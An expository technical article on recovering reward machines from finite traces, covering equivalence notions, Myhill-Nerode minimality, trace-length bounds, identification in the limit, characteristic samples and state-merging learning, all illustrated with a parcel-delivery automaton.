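# Identifiability of reward automata from finite traces

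## Reward machines, traces and what counts as recovering one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. In the textbook version, the reward depends only on the agent's current state and action. Many ordinary tasks don't fit this. For example, a courier who rings at a customer's door has earned her fee only if she fetched the parcel first, and nothing about the door shows whether she did. A reward machine is a finite automaton for such tasks. It reads the events of an episode one at a time, moves between a few internal nodes, and outputs a reward at each move, so the reward for an event can depend on what happened before it.

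Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed reward machines in 2018, and their *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the standard account. They reasoned that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent may as well see how the program works and learn faster. Identifiability is the reverse problem, in which an observer has to reconstruct the machine from finitely many finite records of events, with or without the rewards. How much the observer can recover depends on what the records contain and, less obviously, on when two machines count as the same.

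### The environment and the machine

The environment is a Markov decision process with a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A labelled environment also has a finite set AP of events (formally, atomic propositions) and a labelling function L that gives the event the agent sees in each state. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) attaches exactly one event to each state. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) attaches a set of propositions to each transition (s, a, s′). The second form can be converted to the first by treating each set as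 one event and each transition as a state of a larger environment.

A reward machine over the same events consists of

- a finite set U of nodes, with a start node u_I;
- a transition function δ, where δ(u, e) is the node that follows u when the machine reads event e;
- a reward function ρ, where ρ(u, e) is the number it pays on that move.

This object is a Mealy machine with real-valued outputs, meaning an automaton whose outputs are attached to its transitions rather than its nodes. Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow a more general kind, which assigns a reward function over states and actions to each node, and they reserve the term "simple reward machine" for the kind that outputs a number. Their machines can also have terminal nodes, each of which is equivalent to a node that the machine never leaves and where the reward is always 0.

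Let δ*(σ) be the node that the machine reaches from u_I after reading the event sequence σ. The machine stores no other information about σ, and because it has only finitely many nodes, this limits the rewards it can represent. A single node suffices for a reward that depends only on the latest event. For rewards that depend on the past, Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can distinguish histories only as far as a finite set of regular expressions can. For example, it can give a reward on the third visit to a room, but not a reward whose size depends on an unbounded count of visits.

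### A delivery task

The running example has two events, p (pick up) and d (deliver), and three nodes: u0 (nothing carried), u1 (carrying) and u2 (done). The reward is 1 when d occurs while the agent is carrying the parcel, and 0 otherwise.

| Node | On reading p | On reading d |
|---|---|---|
| u0 | go to u1, pay 0 | stay in u0, pay 0 |
| u1 | stay in u1, pay 0 | go to u2, pay 1 |
| u2 | stay in u2, pay 0 | stay in u2, pay 0 |

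It closely resembles the coffee reward machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, which gives an office robot a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to a desk without stepping on any decorations.

A trace is a finite sequence of events, together with the rewards paid along it where the observer sees them. Three traces of the delivery machine:

| Events | Nodes, from the start | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
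| p d | u0, u1, u2 | 0, 1 |
| d d p | u0, u0, u0, u1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| d p p d p d | u0, u0, u1, u1, u2, u2, u2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

In the last row, d occurs three times, with rewards 0, 1 and 0. The first d comes too early, and the third comes after the delivery is complete. An observer could not distinguish these two zeros from the rewards alone. Continuing the trace shows that u0 and u2 are different nodes, because p d earns 1 after a failed d but 0 after a completed delivery.

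The smallest environment that works has two states, a depot that emits p and a door that emits d. The episode starts in either state with probability one half, and at each step the agent chooses to stay where it is or go to the other state. An event sequence is *attainable* if the environment can produce it with positive probability under some choice of actions. Formally, e₀ … eₖ is attainable when there are states s₀, …, sₖ and actions a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ such that μ₀(s₀) > 0, P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) > 0 for every i < k, and L(sᵢ) = eᵢ for every i ≤ k. In the two-state environment, every non-empty sequence of p's and d's is attainable, so there are 2ᵏ attainable sequences of length k. If the agent could go only to the door from the depot, no attainable sequence would contain p twice in a row.

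### The product of the two

Seen from the states alone, the rewards in the delivery task look erratic: arriving at the door sometimes pays and sometimes doesn't. The cure is to let the agent keep track of the node. The product process has pairs (s, u) as its states and the same actions as before, and it moves by

P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

paying ρ(u, L(s′)) on the way. The environment draws s′, the machine reads the event of s′, and the node changes accordingly. The starting state counts as well: the machine reads L(s₀) before the agent takes its first action. The product is an ordinary Markov decision process, so all the standard theory applies to it, and Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task.

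In the delivery task, the product has six pairs, but only four ever occur. An agent at the depot has just produced a p, so the machine is in u1 or u2 there. At the door it is in u0 or u2. An observer of this environment therefore never sees how the agent would behave at the depot with the machine in u0, however long they watch.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Sometimes the observer sees only the agent's behaviour, not its rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal for it. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One reason to infer the reward rather than copy the behaviour is that the reward remains informative when circumstances change. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress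 that predicting an agent in a new environment requires the specific reward it faces, not just any reward that fits its behaviour in the present environment.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour. Changing the theory of how agents choose does not remove the problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers agents that are exactly optimal, agents that trade reward against randomness, and agents that choose by a softmax rule. In each case, many rewards are compatible with the same policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason.

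There is a second ambiguity, in the other direction, and this one has a fix. A reward usually has more than one optimal policy. Once the parcel is delivered nothing pays any more, so in u2 the courier may wander as she likes, and two perfectly optimal couriers with the same machine can behave quite differently. "The policy that this machine induces" would then not refer to anything. Much of the literature gets round this by adding an entropy term to the objective. For the product process, the agent maximises

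J(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + λ H(π(· | sₜ, uₜ)) ) ],

where rₜ is the reward of step t, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the action probabilities, and λ > 0 sets how much randomness is worth. As Cao and colleagues set out, the solution has a simple form. Let Q(s, u, a) be the expected reward of taking action a in (s, u) plus γ times the expected value V of the pair that follows. Then

V(s, u) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, u, a) / λ) and π(a | s, u) = exp((Q(s, u, a) − V(s, u)) / λ).

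The equation for V is called the soft Bellman equation. It has exactly one solution, so the softmax rule on the right gives exactly one policy. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives uniqueness in these two steps for a broad family of regularisers. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal policy is unique at every positive λ, even when the state space is infinite.

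For the delivery task one can solve the equation by hand or nearly so. With γ = 0.9, the probability that the agent heads for the depot comes out as follows (it depends on the node alone, because both moves are open from both places):

| Node | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | No entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1 |
| u1 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0 |
| u2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | anything |

At λ = 1 a reward of 1 barely affects the agent's behaviour, because the entropy term already adds log 2, about 0.69, at each step where the agent chooses evenly between two actions. At λ = 0.1 the agent mostly does the task. In u2 the actions are tied, and the entropy term makes the agent choose evenly between them. Every action has positive probability at every node, so an observer who could watch for ever would eventually see every attainable trace.

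This is a fairly strong modelling assumption, because a human courier's lapses may not follow a softmax with a known λ. The assumption gives each machine one definite policy in a given environment, so that its policy can be compared with another machine's.

### Four ways to be the same machine

Suppose an observer reconstructs a machine R′ and the true machine is R. "R′ is right" could mean four things, listed from most to least demanding.

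1. R and R′ are *identical up to renaming*. There is a one-to-one map f from the nodes of R onto the nodes of R′ that takes start node to start node and respects both functions: f(δ(u, e)) = δ′(f(u), e) and ρ(u, e) = ρ′(f(u), e) for every node and event.
2. R and R′ are *input-output equivalent*. They pay the same rewards on every event sequence, attainable or not.
3. R and R′ are *equivalent on attainable traces*. They pay the same rewards on every event sequence that the given environment can produce.
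4. R and R′ are *policy-equivalent*. In the given environment, their optimal policies under the entropy-regularised objective prescribe the same action probabilities after every attainable history.

Shehab and colleagues use policy equivalence as their definition of recovery. They compare the two policies through what they call the prefix tree policy, which lists action probabilities by state and event history. It leaves out the nodes because an outside observer never sees them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) keeps the same definition for an observer who doesn't see the events either, replacing sequences of events with sequences of states.

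Renaming and input-output equivalence depend only on the machines. Equivalence on attainable traces also depends on the environment, and policy equivalence depends on the environment, γ and λ. Cao and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, an observer who sees the optimal policies for one reward under two different discount factors can determine that reward up to an additive constant. So two rewards with the same optimal policies at γ = 0.9 may well have different ones at γ = 0.5.

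Each kind of sameness implies the next one on the list. Take renaming first. If f is the map between the nodes, then after any sequence σ the machine R stands at some node u and R′ stands at f(u). This holds before the first event, since f matches the start nodes, and each further event preserves it, since f respects the transitions. The two machines therefore pay the same at every step of every sequence. The step from input-output equivalence to equivalence on attainable traces is immediate, because the attainable sequences are some of the sequences. (In the two-place delivery environment they are all of them, so there the two notions coincide.)

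Shehab and colleagues call the last implication clear for input-output equivalent machines, and it also holds for machines that agree only on attainable traces. To show this, we can treat the whole history h = (s₀, …, sₜ) as the state, ignoring the machine's nodes. When the environment moves to s′, the reward is whatever the machine outputs for the event L(s′) after that history. Two machines that are equivalent on attainable traces give the same reward at every step that can occur, so they define the same decision process over histories.

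We can assign each history the optimal value V(s, u) of the pair it leads to in the product of R with the environment. These values satisfy the soft Bellman equation of the history process, because the equation at h is the product's equation at the corresponding pair. The values that come from R′ satisfy it too. The equation has only one bounded solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two bounded candidates reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, so two solutions must be equal. The values therefore agree at every attainable history. The expected rewards agree as well, so Q also agrees, and the softmax formula gives equal action probabilities. There are infinitely many histories, but the uniqueness theorem of Jhaveri and colleagues is not limited to finite state spaces. Without the entropy term the implication fails, because two copies of the same machine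 can have different optimal policies when the agents break ties differently in u2.

None of the implications reverses in general, and the following sections show where each reversal fails. If the delivery machine is given a fourth node and alternates between that node and u2 after the delivery, always giving reward 0, every trace gets the same rewards as before, but no renaming turns four nodes into three. Because anyone can pad a machine this way, recovery up to renaming is a sensible aim only among minimal machines, those with the fewest nodes. For input-output equivalence, the minimal machine is unique up to renaming. For attainable traces, Xu and colleagues report a counterexample from their experiments. Their algorithm learned a machine for a car that must obey right-of-way rules, and this machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every label sequence the road map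 allowed. For policies, adding 5 to every reward of the delivery machine changes the rewards on every trace but not the agent's behaviour. Potential shaping, which adds the discounted change of a potential function to the reward, has the same effect but is harder to notice.

The right criterion for treating two machines as equivalent depends on what the machine is for, and weaker criteria can discard useful information. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that looks for a cookie in a building where it sees only the room it is in. The paper shows three machines that all give a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and 0 otherwise. One of them predicts the reward correctly but gives the agent almost no help. Another has four nodes, which record whether there is a cookie and, once the agent has looked, which room the cookie is in. An observer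 who recorded only events and rewards in that building would have no reason to prefer one of these two machines over the other.

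## Every event sequence can be tried and its rewards seen

Suppose the observer can feed the machine any sequence of events, see the reward at every step, then reset the machine to its start node and try another sequence. Only the nodes are hidden. Any ambiguity that remains under these conditions also remains when the observer sees less.

The ability to restart matters. In the delivery task, the machine stays in u2 after the first delivery and gives a reward of 0 whatever happens, so a single unbroken run would show the observer only one route from u0 to u2.

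### Histories with the same future

For a non-empty event sequence σ, r(σ) is the reward that the machine outputs on the last event. The rewards along a trace are the values of r on its successive prefixes, so an observer who knew the whole function r would learn nothing more from traces.

Two histories σ and τ are equivalent, written σ ~ τ, when r(σw) = r(τw) for every non-empty sequence w. A sequence w for which the two sides differ is a distinguishing continuation for σ and τ. Rewards already given do not affect equivalence. The courier's latest reward is 1 after p d and 0 after p d d, but the two histories are equivalent because every later reward is 0 in both cases.

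John Myhill and Anil Nerode introduced the original version of this relation in the 1950s, for automata that accept or reject a sequence instead of assigning it rewards. Their theorem says that a finite automaton can recognise a set of sequences exactly when the relation has finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one node per class. Maletti's *Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Sequential Transducers over Unique GCD-Monoids* extends the result to transducers, which are automata that write output as they read. Transducers need some extra algebra because two of them can write the same output at different steps. A reward machine has to give each reward at a fixed step, which keeps the proof short.

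In the version of the theorem for reward machines, a function r comes from some reward machine exactly when ~ has finitely many classes. The minimal machine for r then has one node per class and is unique up to renaming the nodes.

To prove it, take any machine that gives the rewards specified by r. If σ and τ lead to the same node, every continuation yields the same rewards after both, so σ ~ τ. Inequivalent histories therefore lead to different nodes, and the machine has at least as many nodes as ~ has classes.

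We can build a machine with exactly that many nodes by making each class a node. Let [σ] be the class of σ and ε the empty sequence. The machine starts at [ε], and on event e it moves from [σ] to [σe] and outputs the reward r(σe). The move and the reward don't depend on which member of the class we pick. If σ ~ τ, then r(σe) = r(τe) because e is itself a continuation, and σe ~ τe because continuing σe with w is the same as continuing σ with ew, and likewise for τ. So after reading any σ, the machine is at [σ] and has output the rewards that r specifies.

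Uniqueness follows by counting. Suppose ~ has n classes and R is any machine for r with n nodes. Histories from different classes reach different nodes, so histories from exactly one class reach each of the n nodes. Let f send each node of R to the class of the histories that reach it. Then f is one-to-one and onto, and it sends the start node to the start node. If σ reaches u, then σe reaches δ(u, e), so f(δ(u, e)) = [σe], which is where the class machine goes from f(u) on e. Both machines give reward r(σe) on that move, so f is a renaming.

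The argument relies on every sequence being available as a continuation, and uniqueness can fail when the environment rules some of them out.

The theorem also shows which rewards no reward machine can produce, including some that only take the values 0 and 1. For example, suppose the reward is 1 whenever a delivery makes the number of deliveries equal the number of pickups, and 0 otherwise. Consider one history of i pickups and another of j pickups, where i and j are different and i is at least 1. If i deliveries follow, the last one earns a reward of 1 after i pickups but 0 after j pickups. Each number of pickups therefore has its own class, so there are infinitely many classes and no machine with finitely many nodes can produce this reward.

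### The classes of the delivery machine

The histories ε, p and p d lead to the states u0, u1 and u2, respectively. Two continuations are enough to tell these states apart. The table gives the reward on the last event of each continuation.

| History | Node | Continue with d | Continue with p d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | u0 | 0 | 1 |
| p | u1 | 1 | 1 |
| p d | u2 | 0 | 0 |

The continuation d separates u0 from u1 and u1 from u2. Neither d nor p separates u0 from u2, because both nodes give a reward of 0 for any one event. Separating them takes a second event, as in p d. There are thus at least three classes, and the delivery machine has only three nodes, so there are exactly three classes and the machine is minimal.

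The class of ε contains the histories without any p. The class of p contains those with at least one p and no d after the first p. The class of p d contains the rest, where a d comes somewhere after a p. No continuation separates the two idle nodes of the padded four-node machine, so the construction merges them.

### How long the traces have to be

The relation ~ refers to infinitely many continuations, and no observer can try them all. Finitely many are enough if the observer knows an upper limit on the number of nodes. If two machines with at most N nodes each are not input-output equivalent, they give different rewards on some trace of length at most 2N − 1.

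For the proof, we combine the nodes of both machines into one set of at most 2N nodes. For each k, we group the nodes that give the same rewards on all event sequences of length up to k. At k = 0 there is a single group. As k grows, groups can split but never merge.

Two nodes share a group at level k + 1 exactly when they give the same reward for each single event and, for each event, their successors share a group at level k. So if the groups are the same at levels k and k + 1, they never change again. Until then, each increase in k adds at least one group. There is one group at the start and there can be at most 2N, so the number of groups can increase at most 2N − 1 times. Because the machines are not equivalent, their start nodes must end up in different groups, and this happens by k = 2N − 1. Some sequence of at most 2N − 1 events therefore produces different rewards in the two machines.

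The same counting argument works when the machines differ in size. If a machine with n nodes and another with m nodes are not equivalent, they give different rewards on some trace of length at most n + m − 1.

With N = 3 and two events, trying the 2⁵ = 32 traces of length five is enough. Shorter traces are prefixes of these, so the observer records 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 rewards. Any two machines with at most three nodes that produce all 62 rewards are equivalent, and if both are minimal, they differ at most in their node names.

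One might suspect that 2N − 1 is a pessimistic figure and that shorter traces usually do. For the delivery machine they don't. Suppose the observer tries all traces up to a certain length and then looks for the smallest machines that fit, counting machines that differ only by renaming as one:

| All traces up to length | Nodes in the smallest machine that fits | Number of such machines |
|---|---|---|
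| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |

At length one, every reward is 0 and a one-node machine fits all the traces. The trace p d, with rewards 0 and 1, requires a second node. At length three, exactly one two-node machine fits all eight traces, but it is wrong. It gives a reward of 1 for every completed round of pickup and delivery, however many rounds there have been. An observer could easily stop here, because no smaller machine fits and no other machine of this size does.

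Of the sixteen traces of length four, only p d p d contradicts the wrong machine, which would reward the second delivery although the true machine does not. The observer must then add a third node, u2, but doesn't yet know where the machine goes from there. It might stay in u2 or return to u0 after a further p, and likewise after a further d, which makes four candidates. Both nodes give a reward of 0 on whatever single event comes next, so no trace of length four can distinguish the candidates. The length-five traces p d p p d and p d d p d rule out the three wrong ones.

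This guarantee requires all 2¹⁹ = 524,288 traces of length nineteen for ten nodes and two events, and about 19 trillion for ten nodes and five events. Most of these traces are redundant, so a well-chosen sample can be far smaller.

### Guessing without being told

If the observer does not know N, it can never tell from the table above when to stop. E. Mark Gold's model of identification in the limit, published in its standard form in 1967, describes what is still possible. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples and states a guess after each one. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then keeps the same correct guess forever, even if it never knows that it has reached that point.

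Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, illustrates the model with a teacher who has a set of numbers in mind. The learner hears that 6 and 18 belong to the set and guesses the multiples of 6. The number 60 fits this guess but 14 does not, so after hearing 14 the learner guesses the even numbers. The teacher never comments on a guess. Shafer compares this with science, where observations can contradict a hypothesis but never prove it correct.

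In Gold's basic model, the learner sees only members of the set being learned. Shafer points out that the model also covers learning functions, if each example pairs an input with its value. Here the input is an event sequence and the value is the list of rewards along it. The examples can come in any order that is fair, meaning that every event sequence eventually appears.

Consider a learner that always guesses a smallest machine consistent with the data so far. It assigns reward 0 to any move that the data have not exercised. It also numbers the nodes in a fixed manner and breaks ties between candidates by a fixed order, so that it doesn't wander for ever between renamed copies of one machine. (Shafer's formal definition requires the learner to settle on a single description, and correct guesses in endlessly changing notation would not count.)

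Let n be the number of nodes of the true minimal machine. This machine is always consistent with the data, so the learner never guesses a machine with more than n nodes. By the length bound, every wrong machine with at most n nodes gives different rewards from the true one on some trace of length at most 2n − 1. There are finitely many such traces, and each eventually appears. Once they all have, every consistent machine with at most n nodes is equivalent to the true one. A smallest consistent machine is then the true minimal machine up to renaming, and the tie-breaking rule ensures that the learner always chooses the same naming. The learner has made only finitely many guesses before then, so only finitely many are wrong.

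In the delivery task, the learner makes its last correction no later than when it has seen p d p p d, p d d p d and every shorter sequence. It may find the right machine earlier if a tie-break happens to select it.

Preferring small machines is convenient, but convergence doesn't require it. In Shafer's account, a learner in Gold's model can fail by over-generalising. It settles on a set that is too large, and no member of the true, smaller set ever contradicts it. This failure is the source of Gold's negative theorem about learning from positive examples, which applies to an observer who sees only successes. Complete reward data rule out this failure, because two different reward functions on the same event sequences must assign different values to at least one sequence, and the correct value, once it appears, contradicts the wrong function. A learner could therefore list all reward machines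 with rational rewards in any computable order and always guess the first that fits the data so far. Every wrong machine listed before the true one would be ruled out after finitely many examples.

The list could also include programs with unbounded memory, such as the bonus for equal numbers of pickups and deliveries, provided each program always halts with a reward. Having a finite number of nodes adds the length bound, which gives a definite set of traces after which the smallest-machine learner must be right.

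Gold's model also does not account for the computation needed to make a guess. In 1978 Gold showed that finding a smallest automaton consistent with an arbitrary finite sample is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The problem remains hard for Mealy machines, even when the data consist of a single long trace over two events, with the output after each event. If the sample contains every trace up to some length, an algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the sample, although the sample grows exponentially with that length.

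### Why the learner can never be sure

In Gold's model, the learner eventually settles on a correct machine, but no finite set of traces can show that the machine is correct. For any such set and any machine that fits it, a larger machine also fits it but gives different rewards on some longer trace.

Adding a counter to any reward machine that fits the data produces a different machine that also fits it. Let m be the length of the longest trace in the data. Each node of the new machine is a pair (u, i), where u is a node of the old machine and i counts the events so far, starting at 0 and stopping at m. The new machine follows the old machine's transitions and gives the same rewards while i is below m, then gives 1 more than the old machine on every later event. Their rewards therefore differ on every trace of length m + 1.

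The delivery task also has a rival machine that looks less contrived. In this machine, the courier's contract renews a fixed number ℓ of events after a rewarded delivery. The machine then returns to u0, and the next parcel earns a reward again. A row of ℓ nodes that give no reward replaces u2. Any event leads from each node to the next, and from the last node back to u0. The earliest rewarded delivery takes two events, the wait takes ℓ, and the next pickup and delivery take two more, so this machine and the original give the same rewards on every trace before event ℓ + 4.

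An observer who had tried all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ event sequences of length 1,000 could not exclude a contract that renews after 997 events, which is a machine with 999 nodes. The observer would have detected any smaller rival, because the bound n + m − 1, with n = 3, guarantees that the rewards of a rival with m nodes differ on some sequence of length at most m + 2. The observer can therefore conclude, without any assumption, that the true machine is either the delivery machine or one with at least 999 nodes. How reassuring this is depends on whether a machine that large is credible, which cannot be judged from the traces.

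Edward F. Moore proved an early version of this limit in a 1956 paper on thought experiments with sequential machines. In Moore's setup, an experimenter chooses the inputs to a finite automaton and sees only its outputs. Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have produced the same outcome, although the two could be told apart by a further experiment. The result holds even if the experimenter has several copies of the machine, which corresponds to restarting the reward machine. Moore dealt with this limit by assuming in advance that the machine belongs to a class with a known number of internal states, and the bound N serves the same purpose here.

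The bound N could come from the hardware, since a reward function that runs on a device with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ nodes. Ten bits give N = 1,024 and traces of length 2,047, and there are far too many traces of that length to try. A designer can provide a more useful bound by stating that the task has no more than four stages, but the observer then relies on the designer's word as much as on the traces.

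### Objectives on infinite runs

Everything so far depends on the machine giving rewards step by step, but some objectives apply only to infinite runs. For example, a depot manager might require that the courier keep returning for more parcels, written "p infinitely often". An infinite run either satisfies this objective or doesn't, and the courier receives no rewards along the way.

No finite trace confirms or refutes such an objective, because any trace can be extended with endless p's, which would satisfy it, or endless d's, which would violate it. Nor does any finite trace confirm or refute the opposite objective, "p only finitely often". An observer who sees only finite traces, with no verdict on the infinite runs that extend them, therefore cannot tell the two objectives apart, however long the traces are, even with a known bound on the size of the automaton.

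A finite trace can confirm or refute some objectives on infinite runs. It can confirm "p at least once" but never refute it, and it can refute "never d" but never confirm it. It can neither confirm nor refute "p infinitely often".

The problem could be solved with verdicts on infinite runs that consist of a finite beginning followed by a repeating block, such as "p d, then d for ever". Any two different objectives that finite automata can express disagree on at least one such run. A person who understands the objective can often give these verdicts, but they can't be obtained by watching runs, however long one watches.

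Step-by-step rewards avoid the difficulty because two different reward machines must differ at some first step, and the trace up to that step is finite. A finite prefix also approximately determines the discounted return of an infinite run. If two runs have the same events for the first k steps, their returns differ by at most γᵏD / (1 − γ), where D is the gap between the largest and the smallest reward. In the delivery task with γ = 0.9, two runs that agree for the first 50 steps have returns within about 0.05 of each other. In contrast, however many initial steps two runs share, p may occur infinitely often in one and not in the other. The discounted return of a reward machine therefore can't reproduce the verdict on "p infinitely often".

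A machine that gives a reward of 1 on every p has a single node, so an observer would identify it at once, but it rewards something other than what the manager requires. With γ = 0.9, a run with ten p's at the start and none afterwards has a return of about 6.5. A run with a p at the first step and at every twentieth step after that, forever, has a return of about 1.1, although only the second run satisfies the manager's requirement.

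## Finite samples that are enough to fix the machine

An observer who knows that the delivery machine has at most three nodes can identify it from eight well-chosen traces instead of all 32 traces of length five. Researchers in grammatical inference, the study of how to recover automata and grammars from examples, call such a set a characteristic sample.

Whether a sample is characteristic depends on the learner, the procedure that turns samples into machines. A sample S is characteristic for a machine R and a learner if the learner returns a machine equivalent to R from S and from every larger sample that contains S and agrees with R. *Constructing deterministic ω-automata from examples by an extension of the RPNI algorithm* (Bohn and Löding, 2021) gives this definition for automata that accept or reject, and it carries over directly to rewards.

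The clause about larger samples prevents cheating. Without it, a teacher and a learner could number all reward machines with rational rewards in advance and agree that a sample with a single trace of length i stands for machine number i. One trace would then "identify" any machine, regardless of the rewards in the trace. The clause rules this out because the code fails when someone adds a second correct trace.

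With the clause in place, the information that identifies the machine has to be in the rewards. Suppose S is characteristic for R, S′ is characteristic for R′ with the same learner, and R and R′ are not equivalent. If both machines agreed with every trace in S ∪ S′, the learner would have to return both R and R′ from that combined sample, which is impossible. So the two machines give different rewards on at least one trace in S ∪ S′.

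### Building the sample

Someone who knows the minimal machine can construct a characteristic sample in four steps.

1. For each node, find the shortest event sequence that reaches it, called its access trace. A fixed order on the events settles ties.
2. Extend each access trace by each single event.
3. Choose a set of continuations such that any two nodes give different rewards on at least one of them.
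4. Follow every access trace and every extension with every continuation, and record the rewards.

The access traces of the delivery machine are the empty sequence ε, p and p d. Their extensions are d, p, p p, p d, p d p and p d d, of which p and p d are already access traces. The continuations d and p d separate all three nodes. Each cell below gives the reward on the last event when the row's trace is followed by the column's continuation.

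| Trace so far | Continue with d | Continue with p d | Matching access trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | itself |
| p | 1 | 1 | itself |
| p d | 0 | 0 | itself |
| d | 0 | 1 | ε |
| p p | 1 | 1 | p |
| p d p | 0 | 0 | p d |
| p d d | 0 | 0 | p d |

The table has fourteen cells. Three repeat a sequence from another cell (for example, p followed by p d is the same as p p followed by d), and three more contain prefixes of longer sequences. That leaves eight traces to run: dd, dpd, ppd, pppd, pdpd, pdppd, pddd and pddpd. They contain 30 events and reveal 18 distinct rewards, while the full set of length-five traces reveals 62.

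To rebuild the machine, we make one node for each access trace and start at the node for ε. From the node for σ, event e leads to the node whose row matches the row of σe. For example, d leads from ε back to ε, and both events lead from p d back to p d. The reward for each move is the last reward of σe, which the sample contains because σe is a prefix of one of its traces. Of the six extensions, only p d has last reward 1, so the machine gives reward 1 only on the move from p to p d.

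No other machine with three or fewer nodes fits the eight traces. The three access traces have different rows, so they must lead to three different nodes. In a machine with only three nodes, each extension must lead to the node with the same row, which fixes every transition. The sample is therefore characteristic for any learner that always returns a smallest consistent machine, since additional correct traces can rule out other machines but never the true one.

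One of the eight traces, pppd, is unnecessary because the row for p p already differs from the rows for ε and p d in the first column. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, use a condition that allows this trace to be omitted, since it requires a distinguishing continuation only when an access trace and an extension (or ε) lead to different nodes.

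The continuations are necessary. The traces d, pp, pdp and pdd cover every transition of the delivery machine, but a two-node machine fits them all because they don't distinguish u2 from u0. Giantamidis and Tripakis give a similar example, in which five traces cover every transition of a four-node machine but their learner still merges two of its nodes.

### How the sample grows with the machine

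In a minimal machine with n nodes and k events, an access trace has at most n − 1 events, because a shortest route never visits a node twice. For any two nodes, a continuation of at most n − 1 events separates them. This follows from the group-splitting argument behind the 2N − 1 bound, applied to the nodes of this one machine. If we add a separating continuation whenever two nodes still have the same row, we need at most n − 1 continuations, because each one splits at least one group.

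The table then has kn + 1 rows and at most n − 1 columns. For n ≥ 2, the sample has at most (kn + 1)(n − 1) traces of at most 2n − 1 events each. With ten nodes and two events, that is 189 traces instead of 524,288. With ten nodes and five events, it is 459 instead of about 19 trillion.

The total length of the traces matters as well as their number, because a few very long traces can contain as much data as many short ones. *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference*, by de la Higuera (1997), measures a sample by the sum of the lengths of its strings. It requires that the learner run in time polynomial in the size of the sample, and that each target have a characteristic sample of size polynomial in the target's size. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) likewise distinguishes the number of examples from their "mass", the total length of what the learner must process.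 For reward machines, the bound above gives a total length of order kn³.

Determinism is essential here. De la Higuera proves that neither nondeterministic finite automata, which may have several possible moves on the same event, nor context-free grammars can meet both demands. For example, suppose a nondeterministic automaton with one event chooses one of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 at the start and accepts if the length of the sequence is not a multiple of it. With an accepting start node and one cycle for each prime, it needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 18 nodes. It accepts every sequence shorter than 210 events and rejects the one of length 210, so telling it apart from an automaton that accepts everything takes a trace of 210 events. As more primes are added, this length grows faster than any polynomial in the number of nodes. For deterministic machines, the length needed is at most polynomial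 in the number of nodes.

### Learning by merging nodes

Finding the smallest machine consistent with an arbitrary sample is NP-hard. State merging instead makes a series of local decisions and never revises them, so it runs in polynomial time but may return a machine that is larger than necessary.

The classic version is RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992 for automata that accept or reject. As Bohn and Löding describe it, RPNI starts from a tree-shaped automaton that accepts exactly the positive examples. It then tries merging pairs of nodes in a fixed order and discards any merge that would make the automaton accept a negative example.

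With rewards, the starting tree has one node for every prefix in the sample, and each branch carries the observed reward. The learner keeps the root and considers the other nodes in order of length, breaking ties alphabetically, so d comes before p. It tries to merge each candidate with the nodes it has already kept, earliest first. If two merged nodes both have a branch for the same event, the learner must also merge the nodes those branches lead to, and so on down the tree. The attempt fails if any of these merges gives one move two different rewards. If a candidate cannot merge with any kept node, the learner keeps it, and its successors become candidates.

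From the eight delivery traces, the learner makes these decisions:

| Candidate | Attempt with ε | Attempt with p | Attempt with p d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | succeeds | | | merge with ε |
| p | fails: pd pays 1, d pays 0 | | | keep |
| p d | fails: pdpd pays 0, pd pays 1 | fails: pdd pays 0, pd pays 1 | | keep |
| p p | fails: ppd pays 1, d pays 0 | succeeds | | merge with p |
| p d d | fails: pddpd pays 0, pd pays 1 | fails: pddd pays 0, pd pays 1 | succeeds | merge with p d |
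| p d p | fails: pdppd pays 0, pd pays 1 | fails: pdpd pays 0, pd pays 1 | succeeds | merge with p d |

Twelve attempts are enough to reduce a tree of 19 nodes to the delivery machine.

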